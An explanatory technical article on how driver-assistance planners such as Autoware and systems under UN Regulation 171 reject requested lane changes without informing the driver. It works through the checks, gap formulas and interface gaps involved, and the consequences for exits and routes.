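# When driving automation drops a requested manoeuvre without telling the driver

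## What a dropped request is

Many new cars can steer and hold their speed on a motorway while the driver watches, and some will also change lanes or take a turn when the driver asks with the indicator, on a screen or by voice. Software called the planner, which picks the car's path and speed for the next few seconds, then checks whether the rules allow the manoeuvre, whether there is a gap and whether the car is physically able to do it. If a check fails, the planner rejects the request and the car carries on as before. A dropped request is one that the planner rejects, or that lapses, without any message to the driver.

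When a request is dropped, a driver on a motorway might signal left and wait for the car to move over, but the car stays in its lane without showing a message or sounding a chime. The owner of a new Tesla Model S described this in a Tesla Motors Club forum thread, *auto lane change working when it wants*. Lane changes had worked well for about 2,000 miles. The owner then drove 150 miles in a day, mostly on a highway with two lanes each way, with Autosteer (Tesla's lane-keeping function) engaged, the speed set to the limit and both hands on the wheel. "When switching the turn lights, nothing happened," the owner wrote, after many attempts. Autosteer kept steering the car all day. The owner had met the only condition they knew of for a lane change, hands on the wheel, and asked the forum for ideas. The driver could not have told from the car's response whether the cause was a dirty camera,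 an unmet condition or a wrong setting.

### The driver's job at Level 2

The owner was the driver throughout. SAE International's *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines levels of driving automation from 0 (none) to 5 (full). At Level 2, the car both steers and controls its speed, while the driver must supervise continuously and remains responsible. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) notes that most driving automation on sale is Level 2. UNECE, the United Nations body for vehicle rules in Europe and beyond, calls Level 2 systems Driver Control Assistance Systems (DCAS). Its *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) states that with these systems there is "no transfer in the driver's responsibility for control of the vehicle".

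The level describes who is responsible for what, and is a poor guide to how much the car can do. Tesla classes Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, as Level 2 in its *Article 39* dashboard, a set of safety evidence for European regulators, even though the system takes motorway exits, drives through roundabouts and turns at city junctions. A driver can ask a more capable Level 2 car for more manoeuvres, so there are more requests that the planner might not carry out, but the driver's responsibility stays the same.

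The SAE standard leaves it to the driver to judge when it is appropriate to switch the automation off. *Unsafe At Any Level* (2020) objects that a driver is unlikely to know, because so many of the tasks inside an automated car are hidden and depend on one another. A dropped request is a fairly pure case of this problem. The driver could make the lane change by hand, and probably would if they knew the car was not going to.

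### Route, manoeuvre, steering and speed

Driving researchers usually split the driving task into three layers, a division that Salvucci (2006), in *Modeling Driver Behavior*, credits to Michon's work of 1985. The top layer, called strategic, is the choice of route. The middle layer, called tactical, consists of manoeuvres such as changing lanes, turning at a junction or accepting a gap in traffic. The bottom layer, called operational, is moment-to-moment steering and speed control.

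A lane-change request and an indicator signal for a turn both belong to the middle layer. A route request belongs to the top layer, but the car can only carry it out as a series of manoeuvres, possibly many minutes apart. UNECE treats manoeuvres along a route as distinct when there is significant separation between them. A car can therefore accept a route at the start of a journey and fail to follow it twenty minutes later, when the planner rejects the one lane change that leads to the exit.

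Meanwhile, the bottom layer continues to hold the car in its lane and manage its distance from the car in front exactly as it did before the request, so the driver feels no change when the system drops the request.

### Two meanings of "silent failure"

Human-factors researchers use the term "silent failure" mostly for problems other than dropped requests, though it sounds as if it covers them. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* (Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues, 2020) calls a failure silent when the automation fails without explicitly alerting the driver. The causes it describes are malfunctions, limits that the system does not recognise, and objects that the system misclassifies or misses. One example is a car that fails to sense the edge of its lane and starts to follow another marking on the road.

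Later simulator studies keep to this sense. George and colleagues had the automation steer towards a motorcyclist as though it had not detected the motorcycle. *From Awareness to Intent* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) defines a silent failure as a hazard that the software has not detected, or a planned path that conflicts with one, with no takeover request (a prompt to the driver to resume manual control). The car cannot warn the driver in these cases because its software has not detected the problem.

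When the car drops a request, its planner has received the instruction, run its checks and got a negative result. That result is already in the car's computer while the driver is still waiting for the car to move, so the car could tell the driver without a better camera or better perception.

Computer scientists have neater words for the difference. Avizienis et al., in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, separate signalled failures from unsignalled ones, and they put two steps before any warning: a mechanism has to detect the loss of service, and then the system has to signal it. The missed motorcyclist fails at detection. The dropped request gets past detection and stops short of the signal. (Confusingly, the same taxonomy uses "silent failure" for yet another thing, a system that delivers no service at all, like a computer that stops sending messages to its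 network. A car that drops a lane change is still steering.)

A dropped request may not be a failure. If there was a lorry alongside, the planner was right to reject the manoeuvre. Avizienis et al. recognise that a system may do exactly what its specification requires and still be unacceptable to its users, in which case the fault lies in the specification. If a car's designers never called for a message to the driver, the fault seems to be that omission rather than the refusal.

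The claim that the car has a refusal to report plainly holds for a planner that works through a list of checks. It is less clear for FSD, which Tesla describes as a neural network that learns from human driving and whose path comes from "continuous probabilistic optimization", because there may be no single failed check to name. But software can still compare the driver's indicator input with the car's planned path. It could at least report that the car is staying in its lane, even where it could not give the reason.

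For some real silences, it is hard to tell which meaning applies. In *Silence Is Not Assurance*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026) compared the lane-detection status on the dashboards of 13 production models from three manufacturers with the confidence of an independent camera system watching the same road, and used the driver's steering as further evidence. They estimate that the dashboards reported only 47% of the seconds in which the markings were hard to perceive. They had no access to the cars' own perception software, so any silent second could be a missed detection or a detection that the display logic withheld. The results differed greatly between makes, and Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that reporting design accounts for part of the gap.

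### How a request drops

A lane-change request can fail at several points between the driver moving the indicator stalk and the car reaching the next lane, and each failure looks a little different to the driver. The cases below count as dropped requests only if the system gives the driver no message.

The planner may reject a request immediately because a precondition is not met. Kia's *Highway Lane Change Assist operation* lists typical preconditions: the driver's hands must be on the wheel, there must be no risk of collision on the side the car is moving towards and no collision warning showing, the lane lines must be broken, the car must be near the middle of its lane, and the road must qualify. In the forum thread *fsd and trouble with hov lanes*, a Tesla owner in Phoenix describes trying to enter and leave high-occupancy vehicle lanes. The turn signal comes on, "but the car refuses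 to make the lane switch". The owner guesses that the solid white line is to blame, which is probably right. The driver cannot tell from the flashing indicator whether the planner has accepted or rejected the request.

In other cases the planner holds the request while it waits for a gap or a junction, then lets it lapse. The driver sees the indicator go out by itself. *making left right turns during fsd on city streets* describes a Model Y whose driver signals for a turn on the approach to an intersection. The signal starts but soon stops, and the car makes no attempt to turn. This happened only in what the post calls "unmapped" driving, which probably means with no destination set. The software may have held the request and timed out, or it may never have been going to act on it, and the driver could not tell which. The indicator can behave in much the same way when the driver has requested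 nothing. In *tesla full self driving thread*, the forum member patgilm (2025) watched FSD put on the right indicator, let it blink four or five times and cancel it without moving over, and then do the same again.

The car can also propose a lane change for the driver to confirm. An older Tesla Model S manual describes how this works. The instrument panel displays a request for confirmation, and the driver confirms by pulling the Autopilot stalk or using the indicator. If the driver does neither within three seconds, a chime sounds as a reminder. Even after the driver confirms, UNECE forbids the system to start the manoeuvre unless, among other things, the target lane is unobstructed, the reason for the manoeuvre still exists and the car will be able to regain stable control afterwards. For example, if the driver agrees to pass a slow lorry and the lorry then takes the exit, the car should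 stay in its lane. If it does so without telling the driver, the driver is arguably worse off than one whose own signal got no response, because the car had proposed the lane change.

A lane change can also end after the car has begun to move sideways. The UNECE regulation counts the manoeuvre from the moment the front tyre crosses the lane marking. The "procedure" starts earlier, with the indicator, and includes the drift towards the line. If the system ends the procedure before carrying out the lane change, the regulation calls this suppression, and the system must inform the driver. Ending the manoeuvre once it has begun is an abort. According to the chapter *Driver assistance system* in Kia's EV6 manual, the lane change function cancels during operation if the car detects a possible collision in the next lane, even when neither of the car's two collision warnings has appeared, so a driver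 can't take the absence of a warning to mean that the lane is clear.

Finally, the car may do something other than what the driver requested. In *does auto lane change work for yall*, an owner describes coming up behind a slower car with Autosteer on and pushing the stalk all the way down, expecting to change lanes. The car surged forward, stayed in its lane, and eventually slowed to follow again. The owner later found that a new driver profile had set automatic lane changes to "off". The request may never have reached the planner's checks, which puts this case at the edge of the definition. It is perhaps also the most misleading case, because a burst of speed just after the signal looks like the start of an overtake.

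### Situation awareness, mode confusion and trust

Three terms from human-factors research describe what may go wrong on the driver's side. The first is situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is going on around them. Endsley's 1988 definition, which *Towards Context-Aware Modeling of Situation Awareness in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2024) applies to drivers, has three levels: perceiving the things in the environment, comprehending what they mean, and projecting what they will do in the near future. When the automation drops a request without telling the driver, the driver can make an error of projection about their own vehicle, expecting a manoeuvre that is no longer coming, even if they are right about every other vehicle on the road.

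*Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) defines a mode as an operating state with its own behaviours, goals and priorities. Mode confusion means believing that the automation is in one state when it is in another, and *Why Autonomous Vehicles Are Not Ready Yet* (2023) links it to wrong assumptions about how the vehicle will behave. It can arise in Level 2 cars because their features can be on or off separately. For example, the owner with the new profile had working steering but no lane changes.

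Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do in the current situation. Drivers who do not understand a system's limits may expect too much of it, according to *Familiarization tours for first-time users of highly automated cars* (2020), while a poor understanding or an unexpected situation can also lead them to underrate it and give up its benefits.

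## How a planner checks and refuses a lane change

Carmakers publish little about how their planners decide, so an open-source planner is the easiest to follow step by step. Autoware is free driving software that companies and research groups adapt for cars, buses and delivery robots. Its developers publish design documents for each part. Autoware's *Lane Change design* describes the module (a self-contained part of the planner) that handles lane changes, and gives the default value of nearly every setting.

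Autoware is an imperfect stand-in for a Level 2 car because its lane changes normally start when the vehicle is not in the lane its route needs, without a driver using the indicator. Autoware's *Behavior Path Planner* lists a module called External Lane Change, which sounds closer to a driver's request, but it is still work in progress. The checks should still apply fairly well to a Level 2 car, because a van in the next lane is in the way whether a route or a driver prompted the lane change. They are also current, since version 2.0.0 still runs the rule-based planner by default and offers a planner that learned from data as an option, according to Autoware's *Architecture 2.0*.

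### From lane markings to candidate paths

The planner first checks the map. The line between the two lanes must be dashed, at least on the side the car is coming from, and the map must have a tag that permits lane changes there. A check like this may be why the Phoenix owner's Tesla would not cross a solid white line.

The module then checks the car's position along the road. The target lane must begin close enough ahead, and no traffic light, crosswalk or intersection can be too near. If the car has stood still for more than three seconds, Autoware treats it as stuck and lets it change lanes near a crosswalk or intersection.

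If the car meets these conditions, the module switches on the indicator and starts searching for a path. The indicator can therefore flash for several seconds before the planner finds a path, if it finds one at all.

A candidate path has two phases. In the preparation phase the car stays in its lane and adjusts its speed. The module works out the length of this phase as

preparation distance = v·t + ½·a·t²

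where v is the car's current speed, t is the preparation time and a is the acceleration along the road. By default t starts at 4 seconds and shrinks while the indicator flashes, down to a minimum of 2 seconds.

In the lane-changing phase the car moves sideways. The formula has the same shape:

lane-changing distance = v₁·T + ½·a₁·T²

v₁ is the speed at the end of the preparation, and a₁ is the acceleration from then on, which the module normally limits so that the car stays within the speed limit. T is the time the car needs to move across, which depends on the width of the lane and how sharply the settings let the car move. By default, sideways acceleration builds up at 0.5 m/s³ to at most 0.4 to 0.65 m/s², so moving across a lane 3.5 m wide takes between six and seven seconds.

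Suppose a car is driving at a steady 50 km/h, which is also the speed limit, and T is 6.5 seconds. It needs about 56 m to prepare and 90 m to change lanes, a total of 146 m. During the first two seconds of indicating, the preparation distance shrinks by as much as the car travels, so the planned lane change still ends at the same spot. After that, the preparation time can't shrink any further, so the end point moves forward with the car by about 14 m every second.

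Suppose a junction is 170 m ahead and a van is alongside. The car can change lanes only if the van clears the gap in a little under four seconds. If the van drops back after five seconds, the planner still rejects the lane change, but now because too little road is left before the junction, not because the van is in the way. The driver, who has been watching the van, would probably expect the car to move over at that point.

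The module often needs only a few candidates. When little of the lane remains, it tries many more, combining preparation times from 4 seconds down to zero in half-second steps with a range of accelerations along the road and sideways. With the default settings, this could produce more than a hundred combinations, and the module has a limit of 50 milliseconds to generate them.

### Validity and safety

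Each candidate then goes through two tests. The validity test checks whether the road allows the manoeuvre. The preparation has to end alongside the target lane, and the lane change has to finish before the current lane runs out and before the next junction or crossing. It also has to leave room for any further lane changes the route needs. By default, the module also rejects a candidate if its preparation phase includes a sharp curve, with a radius under about 33 m.

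The safety test is about other road users. If the car is turning at an intersection or has just left one, the module marks every candidate as unsafe, because someone behind may be about to overtake. It also rejects any candidate that would put part of the car over the far edge of the target lane.

A stopped vehicle further along the target lane can also lead to a rejection. If there is enough room beyond that vehicle, the module delays the lane change until the car has passed it, to avoid getting stuck behind it. The delay is more for convenience than for safety. A driver who sees a clear gap beside the car would have trouble guessing that the planner was waiting to pass a parked van.

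The last part of the safety test is the collision check. Autoware's *Safety Check Utils* describes it in steps. The module predicts where the car and the other vehicle will be at a series of moments. If they overlap at any of them, the path is unsafe. If they do not, the module works out which vehicle is in front and calculates a safe braking distance for the one behind:

braking distance = v_rear·(t_reaction + t_margin) + v_rear²/(2·a_rear) − v_front²/(2·a_front)

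The first term is how far the rear vehicle travels before its driver brakes, plus a margin. The second is how far it travels while braking to a stop, and the third subtracts the distance in which the front vehicle could stop. The module then extends the rear vehicle's outline forward by the resulting distance, widens it a little, and rejects the path if the enlarged outline touches the front vehicle.

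The gap the module requires depends heavily on its settings. By default it allows three seconds for reaction and margin and assumes that both vehicles brake very gently, at only 1 m/s². If the car is doing 40 km/h and the one behind it in the target lane is doing 50 km/h, the required gap is about 76 m. Most people would pull out into a much smaller gap in town. Anyone who installs Autoware can change these numbers, so two vehicles with the same software could treat the same gap differently.

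### Approval, monitoring and abort

The vehicle can take a path automatically if the path is both valid and safe. If the path is valid but unsafe, the module keeps it available, and a human operator can force the vehicle to take it.

The module keeps checking the path after approval. If the path becomes unsafe while the car is still preparing, the module cancels the lane change and the car goes back to following its earlier path. This is roughly what the UN regulation calls suppression. If the car has already started to move across, the module can abort by planning a new path back into the original lane. If the module can neither cancel nor abort, the car continues the lane change and other parts of the planner decide whether it should slow down or stop.

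By default, cancelling is on and aborting is off. This caution seems justified, as the developers warn that the return path is not guaranteed to be safe, that it can overshoot towards the lane on the other side, and that they have done little real-world testing of it.

A car that cancelled a lane change at every brief fluctuation in its sensor data would be unpleasant to ride in, so Autoware makes a lane change harder to start than to continue. When checking whether to cancel, the default settings assume that the vehicle behind reacts faster and brakes harder. For the same two cars as before, at 40 and 50 km/h, this reduces the safe braking distance from 76 m to about 18 m. The module also cancels only after it has counted more than ten unsafe results. In an older design document from TIER IV, a company that contributes to Autoware, the planner passes on paths ten times a second. At that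 rate, the count takes about a second.

After a cancellation, the planner removes the module and starts a new copy of it. The new copy has none of the old one's stored information, so it has no record that an attempt has just failed, and the preparation time goes back to its maximum. If the car still needs to change lanes, the process begins again. Tesla's software is different, but a planner that restarted like this could easily produce what patgilm described, an indicator that blinks a few times, goes out and then comes on again.

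### When no candidate passes

Often the lane change never reaches approval. According to Autoware, if the module finds no candidate that is both valid and safe, it "will continue executing the previously approved path". On an open road, that path is the lane the car is already in.

This is a sensible fallback because the path the car was following a moment ago was fine. It also means the driver feels no change after a refusal or while the planner is still searching.

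A refusal can show in the car's movement when the car has to leave its lane before the lane ends. Where appropriate, the module adds a stopping point to the path, so the car slows down and waits for a gap. A request to overtake a lorry has no such deadline, so the car can stay behind the lorry indefinitely, and nothing about the car's movement shows that the planner has refused the request.

### The gap rule in UN Regulation 171

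Whoever sets up an Autoware vehicle can choose how large a gap it needs to change lanes, but a carmaker seeking approval for a Level 2 system under UN Regulation 171 must meet the minimum set in paragraph 6.2.4.

UNECE requires that a lane change not make a vehicle approaching from behind in the target lane brake harder than 3 m/s². That vehicle starts braking A seconds after the lane change begins, and the gap between the two vehicles must never fall below the distance the car changing lanes travels in one second.

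The gap needed follows from this in three steps, if the car changing lanes holds its speed. Call that speed v, and call the difference between the two speeds d, the closing speed. For the first A seconds the vehicle behind does not brake, so it gains d·A metres. It then brakes at 3 m/s² until the two speeds match, and gains another d²/(2·3) metres while it does so. At that moment the vehicles are as close as they will get, and there must still be one second's travel between them, which is v·1 s. Adding these up:

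gap needed = d·A + d²/(2·3) + v·1 s

If a car is travelling at 100 km/h and another is coming up behind it at 130 km/h, the closing speed is 30 km/h, or 8.3 m/s. If A is 0.4 seconds, the three terms are 3.3 m, 11.6 m and 27.8 m, so the car needs a gap of about 43 m. If A is 1.4 seconds, the first term rises to 11.7 m and the gap to about 51 m.

A is 0.4 seconds if the car has detected the full width of the approaching vehicle for at least one second while drifting towards the line, before the car's front tyre crosses it. Otherwise, A is 1.4 seconds. So if the approaching vehicle is 46 m behind, the planner may go ahead if the sensors have had it in full view for that second, but must refuse if it has only just come out from behind a lorry. In both cases, the driver would see the same vehicle in the mirror, at the same distance and speed.

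A driver can also misjudge the gap because it may shrink while the car is indicating. The regulation normally requires the car to indicate for at least three seconds before it crosses the line, and the gap must be long enough when it crosses. A vehicle closing from behind at 30 km/h gains 25 m in those three seconds. If the driver sees 65 m of clear road in the mirror and signals, the gap will be down to 40 m by the time the car could cross, which is too short even with the smaller value of A.

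The UN rule sets only a minimum distance, and a planner can require much more. For the two cars at 40 and 50 km/h, the rule requires about 14 m with the smaller A, and Autoware's default settings require 76 m. Most of the difference arises because the UN rule assumes the rear vehicle brakes only until it matches the speed of the one in front, while Autoware's formula leaves room for both to brake to a standstill. So when a car stays in its lane, even a driver who has read the regulation can't work out how much more room the planner required.

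### Refusals on an empty road

The rule also applies when the sensors detect no vehicle behind, and the resulting refusals are probably the hardest for a driver to guess. The system must assume that a vehicle is approaching from just beyond sensor range, at the speed limit or 130 km/h, whichever is lower. For this assumed vehicle, A is 0.4 seconds.

Suppose a car is stuck behind a lorry at 60 km/h on a motorway with a 130 km/h limit. The planner must allow for a vehicle approaching from behind at the limit, which would close at 70 km/h, or 19.4 m/s. That vehicle would gain 7.8 m before it brakes and 63 m while it brakes. With a one-second gap, which is 16.7 m at 60 km/h, the car needs to sense about 87 m behind it. If its sensors reach only 80 m, it must refuse the lane change even if nobody is there.

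The braking term grows with the square of the closing speed, so small changes in the car's own speed make a large difference. At 65 km/h, the same car with 80 m sensors just passes the check, and at 80 km/h it would need a range of only about 60 m. The rule is therefore most restrictive behind the slowest lorries, which is when a driver is most likely to want to overtake. If a request fails at 60 km/h and another succeeds a minute later at 70 km/h, the driver may well conclude that the feature is unreliable or that they did something wrong the first time.

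The requirement is stricter when the car proposes the lane change and the driver only confirms it. The system must then assume that the imagined vehicle is travelling 10% over the speed limit, again up to 130 km/h. At 60 km/h on a road with a 100 km/h limit, a lane change that the driver initiates needs about 42 m of rearward sensing, while one that the car proposes needs about 54 m. A car whose sensors reach 50 m could therefore accept the driver's signal there but could not carry out a lane change it proposed itself.

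A target lane that has only just begun is exempt. The lane doesn't extend far back, so no vehicle can be far behind in it, and it is enough for the sensors to detect no vehicle along its length.

If a requested lane change gets no response while a van is alongside, the driver can look over and make a reasonable guess at the reason. On an empty road the cause is the range of the sensors, which the driver cannot see by looking around. The regulation requires that range to account for how the sensors deteriorate over the life of the vehicle, and few owners are likely to know the figure for their own car.

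### Where the reason is lost

In all of these cases, some part of the planner calculates the reason for the refusal, but the planner loses that information in stages before it produces its output.

A lane change can fail for several reasons at once, because the planner tests many candidate paths. If it tries a hundred, it can reject forty for lack of road, fifty because of a van and the rest because they stray over a lane edge. Some of the fifty might have passed without the van, so "vehicle alongside" is a fair explanation, but the planner would need an extra step to work that out. It does not need the explanation to drive, and once it has no usable path, it can go on to the next round of planning.

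The planner then reduces the result to a yes or a no. A planning module in Autoware sends its decisions to the rest of the system through the *RTC Interface*. RTC is short for "request to cooperate", Autoware's arrangement for letting a human operator approve or override a manoeuvre. For each manoeuvre, the module sends a true or false value for whether it is safe, its current state, and the distances to its start and finish, but there is no field for a reason.

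In a GitHub discussion titled *Add new field "requested" in RTC msg*, a developer pointed out that operators saw only "safe" or "unsafe" and had to work out for themselves whether the vehicle was requesting help. The interface has since gained a field for marking a request, but it still doesn't show the operator the cause.

Autoware's *Cooperation* gives the example of a vehicle that has to make two lane changes and then turn left. It makes the first but decides against the second because of an obstacle, so it stops before the intersection. The operator receives the status of that decision, either "activate" or "deactivate", and can force the lane change. The diagram in the documentation shows the obstacle, but the status would be "deactivate" whether the cause was an obstacle, a passing car or a lane that was too short. Even this status is not yet available to outside applications, because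 the developers have not released that part of the interface.

The last difficulty is that the planner repeats its checks. At ten rounds a second, it checks a request that stays open for four seconds about forty times. A check may pass and the next one fail, and the cause of failure can change, as it did with the van and the junction. A message for every round would be useless to a driver, so someone has to decide how many failures in a row count as a refusal. Autoware's lane change design has no such step, and the module keeps trying for as long as the car needs the other lane.

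### Planning factors

Autoware has an interface for explaining what the vehicle is doing. Each planning module can publish planning factors, which Autoware's *Planning* defines as the reasons a module "stops, slows down, shifts, or turns the vehicle". Applications can use them to inform passengers, operators and people nearby.

The definition covers only stops, slowdowns, shifts and turns, which suggests that staying in lane goes unreported. Autoware's *Planning factors* confirms this in its list of what outside applications can receive. The list has 20 reasons for stopping or slowing down, from a stop sign to a pedestrian who may run out, and five kinds of steering manoeuvre, including a lane change. A steering entry has the status "approaching" before the manoeuvre and "turning" during it. No status covers a manoeuvre that the planner considered and rejected.

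One of the 20 reasons for stopping, "rear-check", means that something is behind the vehicle in what would be a human driver's blind spot. An Autoware vehicle can therefore tell its passengers that it has stopped because of a cyclist there. It seems odd, then, that the interface reports nothing if the same cyclist prevents a lane change and the vehicle keeps driving.

A rejected lane change can probably show up indirectly. "Lane change" is also on the list of reasons for stopping or slowing down, so a vehicle that stops at the end of its lane to wait for a gap should be able to report it as the cause. This does not help a driver who wanted to overtake a lorry and is still moving along behind it.

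The message format could carry more information. ROS Index, a catalogue of robotics software, lists the fields of a planning factor inside the planner. Besides position, speed and distance, they include a free-form "detail" field and a set of safety factors. But the standard software that converts planning factors for outside applications leaves the "detail" field empty. A developer could add an entry for a rejected lane change without redesigning the whole interface, but deciding what to tell the driver is harder. The section on reporting a refusal discusses that decision.

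### What developers can see

Developers testing Autoware get far more information than an operator or a passenger would. The planner has a debugging channel that reports the unsafe conditions it meets during a lane change. Developers can also switch on a display, off by default, that draws other vehicles in green if they are safe and red if they are not, and marks the valid candidate paths. The software can therefore identify which vehicle is blocking a lane change.

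The newer parts of Autoware began with a similar gap. Autoware's *Trajectory Selector* collects candidate paths from several planners every 100 milliseconds, checks each one against safety and traffic rules, removes those that fail and publishes the rest. In April 2026, zulfaqar-azmi-t4 pointed out in *feat(trajectory_validator): add evaluation tables to propagate filtering results* that the checking software had no structured way to store why a path had failed. The draft code would add a table that records, for each path, the name of every check, whether the path passed it and the error message if it did not.

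That is close to a reason code, the stored label that a useful message to the driver would need. But the table would stay inside the planner, where the driver could not see it, and version 2.0.0 does not run the selector yet. As of July 2026, ROS Index lists message types called "ValidationReport" in *autoware_internal_planning_msgs*, so the developers may be working towards passing such results on.

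A table of failed checks may not show every lane change that a learned planner drops. According to Autoware, staying in lane and changing lanes can be equally valid choices, and its own learned planner produces only one candidate path by default. If that path stays in the lane, it will pass the checks, so there will be no rejected path to put in the table even though the planner has not carried out the lane change. Only comparing the path with the driver's indicator input would reveal the omission.

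## Refused routes and spoken instructions

A car can accept a route and still fail to follow it, because each lane change has to pass its own checks. Many of these lane changes also have a deadline, because the car must complete them before it reaches an exit.

### An exit two lanes away

Suppose a car is in the left lane of a three-lane motorway, driving at a steady 100 km/h (27.8 m/s), and the right-hand lane leads off at the exit. The car has to change lanes twice. With Autoware's default settings, each lane change takes 4 seconds of preparation and about 6.5 seconds to move across, so the distance needed is

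2 × 27.8 m/s × (4 s + 6.5 s) ≈ 583 m

If the planner starts 1 km before the exit, it has 36 seconds for a manoeuvre that takes 21, which leaves 15 seconds to spare. A line of cars in the middle lane could easily block the first lane change for that long. If the planner checked ten times a second, it would reject that lane change about 150 times because of a car in the next lane, without ever deciding to miss the exit.

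The planner does not have to drop the manoeuvre at 583 m, because it can shorten the preparation. Two lane changes with no preparation still take 13 seconds, or 361 m at this speed.

A driver who takes over also needs enough distance to change lanes. If the driver takes three seconds to grasp the problem and take control, then six seconds for each lane change, including checking mirrors and indicating, two lane changes take 15 seconds, or 417 m at 100 km/h.

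| Distance to the exit | Time left | What stops being possible here |
|---|---|---|
| 583 m | 21 s | Two automatic lane changes with full preparation |
| 417 m | 15 s | The driver learning of the problem and making both lane changes by hand |
| 361 m | 13 s | Two automatic lane changes with no preparation |

The driver's last chance therefore comes 56 m before the planner's. If the planner displayed a message only after trying for as long as it could, the driver would see it two seconds too late. A warning at 583 m would leave the driver six seconds to spare. The assumed times are rough, and a driver can gain some room by slowing down (at 80 km/h, 15 seconds take up only 333 m), but braking on a busy motorway is also risky.

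The situation may be worse if the first lane change succeeds. Once the car has signalled and moved into the middle lane, the driver has good reason to think it is heading for the exit. With one lane to go, the driver would need to know of a problem 250 m before the exit, but the planner could keep attempting the lane change until 181 m before it.

### Stopping, driving past and rerouting

Autoware's validity test checks that a lane change leaves enough road for the later lane changes on the route. It doesn't check for gaps in traffic for those later changes, since the collision check covers only the current one. The test can also produce a puzzling refusal, in which the planner rejects a move into an empty adjacent lane because too little road would remain for the next lane change.

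If traffic blocks the target lane and the car still has several lane changes to make, the car stops before the end of its lane and waits. It has to stop far enough back to leave room for a slow lane change:

minimum distance = preparation distance + minimum speed × lane-changing time + margin

The default minimum speed is 2.78 m/s (10 km/h) and the margin is 2 m. If moving across takes 6.5 seconds, one lane change at that speed needs about 20 m plus the preparation distance, whereas the sideways movement alone takes 181 m at motorway speed. Many people in a city would creep forward and wait for a gap, but doing so on a motorway would be dangerous, so a system built for motorways presumably has to give up the exit instead.

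The plan also affects how far behind a stopped vehicle the car stops. The car normally leaves enough space to pull out, but it stops closer if the lane it needs is more than one lane away, because the extra space would be no use yet. A very attentive driver could infer the plan from that gap, but probably nobody does.

As one more fallback for a car that is running out of lane, Autoware's module computes a "terminal path", which starts at the last point where a lane change can begin. The module does not ensure that this path is safe, so the vehicle can take it only if an operator forces it to. In a Level 2 car, the closest equivalent to that operator is the driver, who would first have to know that the car was stuck.

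A driver will notice if the car stops, although they may put it down to a queue. They can easily miss the car driving past the exit, because the only sign of failure is a road sign going by. If the navigation software then recomputes the route, the map again shows an unbroken line from the car to the destination. The arrival time may jump by a few minutes, but it also does that for ordinary traffic. The software treats the car as back on its route and has no failure to report, so a driver who looks at the map two minutes later can't tell that the car tried to reach an exit and failed.

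Detjen, Geisler and Schneegass proposed nearly the opposite in a workshop paper, *Maneuver-based Driving for Intervention in Autonomous Cars* (2019). They suggest that the car could show a list of upcoming manoeuvres, and that it should ask the passenger for another destination if a blocked road makes the original one unreachable. The list would show the lane change towards the exit, so the driver could see that it had not happened. They had fully autonomous cars in mind, which nobody supervises. The argument for telling the driver seems stronger at Level 2, where the driver could still make the exit by hand.

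### Super Cruise and the exit

General Motors' hands-free system, Super Cruise, changes lanes by itself but leaves highway exits to the driver. *Super Cruise Question*, a staff reply on the support forum of OnStar, GM's connected-car service, lists the reasons for a lane change: to pass slower vehicles, to leave a lane that is ending, to make space for merging traffic and, from the 2026 model year, to follow a route set in the built-in Google Maps. On a highway, the car will move as close to the exit as possible "but will not take the exit for you".

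Super Cruise never takes the exit, however clear the road is. This is a known limit rather than a decision the planner makes on the day, so a driver who has read the reply can plan for it. "As close as possible" is harder to plan for, because the car may have reached the exit lane or may be one lane short because of traffic, and it drives steadily on in both cases. In the first case the driver only has to steer off the motorway. In the second they have to find a gap and change lanes first, perhaps with a few hundred metres to go. The driver can tell which case applies by looking at the lane markings, if they know they need to look.

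Differences between model years can also mislead drivers. Someone used to a 2026 car who borrows an older one can still set a destination and switch on Super Cruise, but the car won't change lanes to follow the route.

### Standing instructions

A driver can also give an instruction long before it applies. *μDrive* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2024) presents a small language in which riders write rules for the planner of Apollo, another open-source driving system. Each rule has a trigger, conditions and actions. For example, a rule can raise the maximum speed by 10 km/h when the car enters a motorway, if the weather is good, and keep it raised until the car leaves. Riders can also give direct commands during the journey, such as to change lanes or recompute the route.

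The software does not add a newly triggered rule that conflicts with an active one, such as a rule that would set the maximum speed to 40 when an active rule sets it to 30. A direct command removes the whole of any rule it conflicts with, so a command about speed can also end an instruction about headlights if the rider put both in the same rule.

This is a tidy way to resolve conflicts, and Wang and colleagues chose a simple design partly so that riders could predict the effects. But if a rider wrote two rules at home and the car dropped one an hour later, the rider would have to remember both rules and notice which was triggered first to know what had happened. Without a message, the rider would probably conclude that the dropped rule's trigger had not occurred.

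### Training a model to decline

All of these systems have rules that reject the request, but newer driving software may have none. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and an instruction in ordinary words, and produces a path for the car. *SafeDriveVLA* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that this design removes the rule-based stage where older software compared the instruction with traffic lights, pedestrians and so on. A single neural network has to learn from examples when to follow an instruction and when not to, so, as with Tesla's FSD, there may be no failed check to report. According to Xie and colleagues, Li Auto has already installed one of these models in customers' cars, and NVIDIA is bringing its Alpamayo model to the Mercedes-Benz CLA.

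Such a model can be trained to decline, and even to give a reason. In *SimLingo*, Renz, Chen and colleagues (2025) began with a flaw in ordinary training data. If an expert driver turns left and someone adds the instruction "turn left" afterwards, the model can often work out the turn from the picture and learn to ignore the words. So they took single moments from simulated drives and computed several possible futures for each, including lane changes, new speeds, driving onto the pavement and heading straight for a traffic cone.

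Each alternative came with a flag for whether it was safe and a sentence stating whether the car could carry it out and, if not, why. Renz and colleagues then trained the model in two modes, each used for half of these examples. In the first, the model had to predict a path for any instruction, however dangerous, but nobody drove the path. In the second, it had to reject unsafe instructions.

The safety flags are limited because other road users in the computed futures replay their recorded movements and do not react to the car. A lane change can therefore count as a collision even if the driver behind would have slowed down and let the car in.

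### Instructions that have no effect

A model that declines unsafe instructions is useful only if it follows safe ones, and the test results for safe instructions are poor. In the original tests, SimLingo predicted the right path for 83% of lane-change instructions, but it did not have to drive that path. Xie and colleagues let it drive in a simulator with no other traffic and every light green, so there was no reason to refuse. It completed none of the lane changes they requested in words. Their own model, SafeDriveVLA, completed 64% of those to the left and 72% of those to the right.

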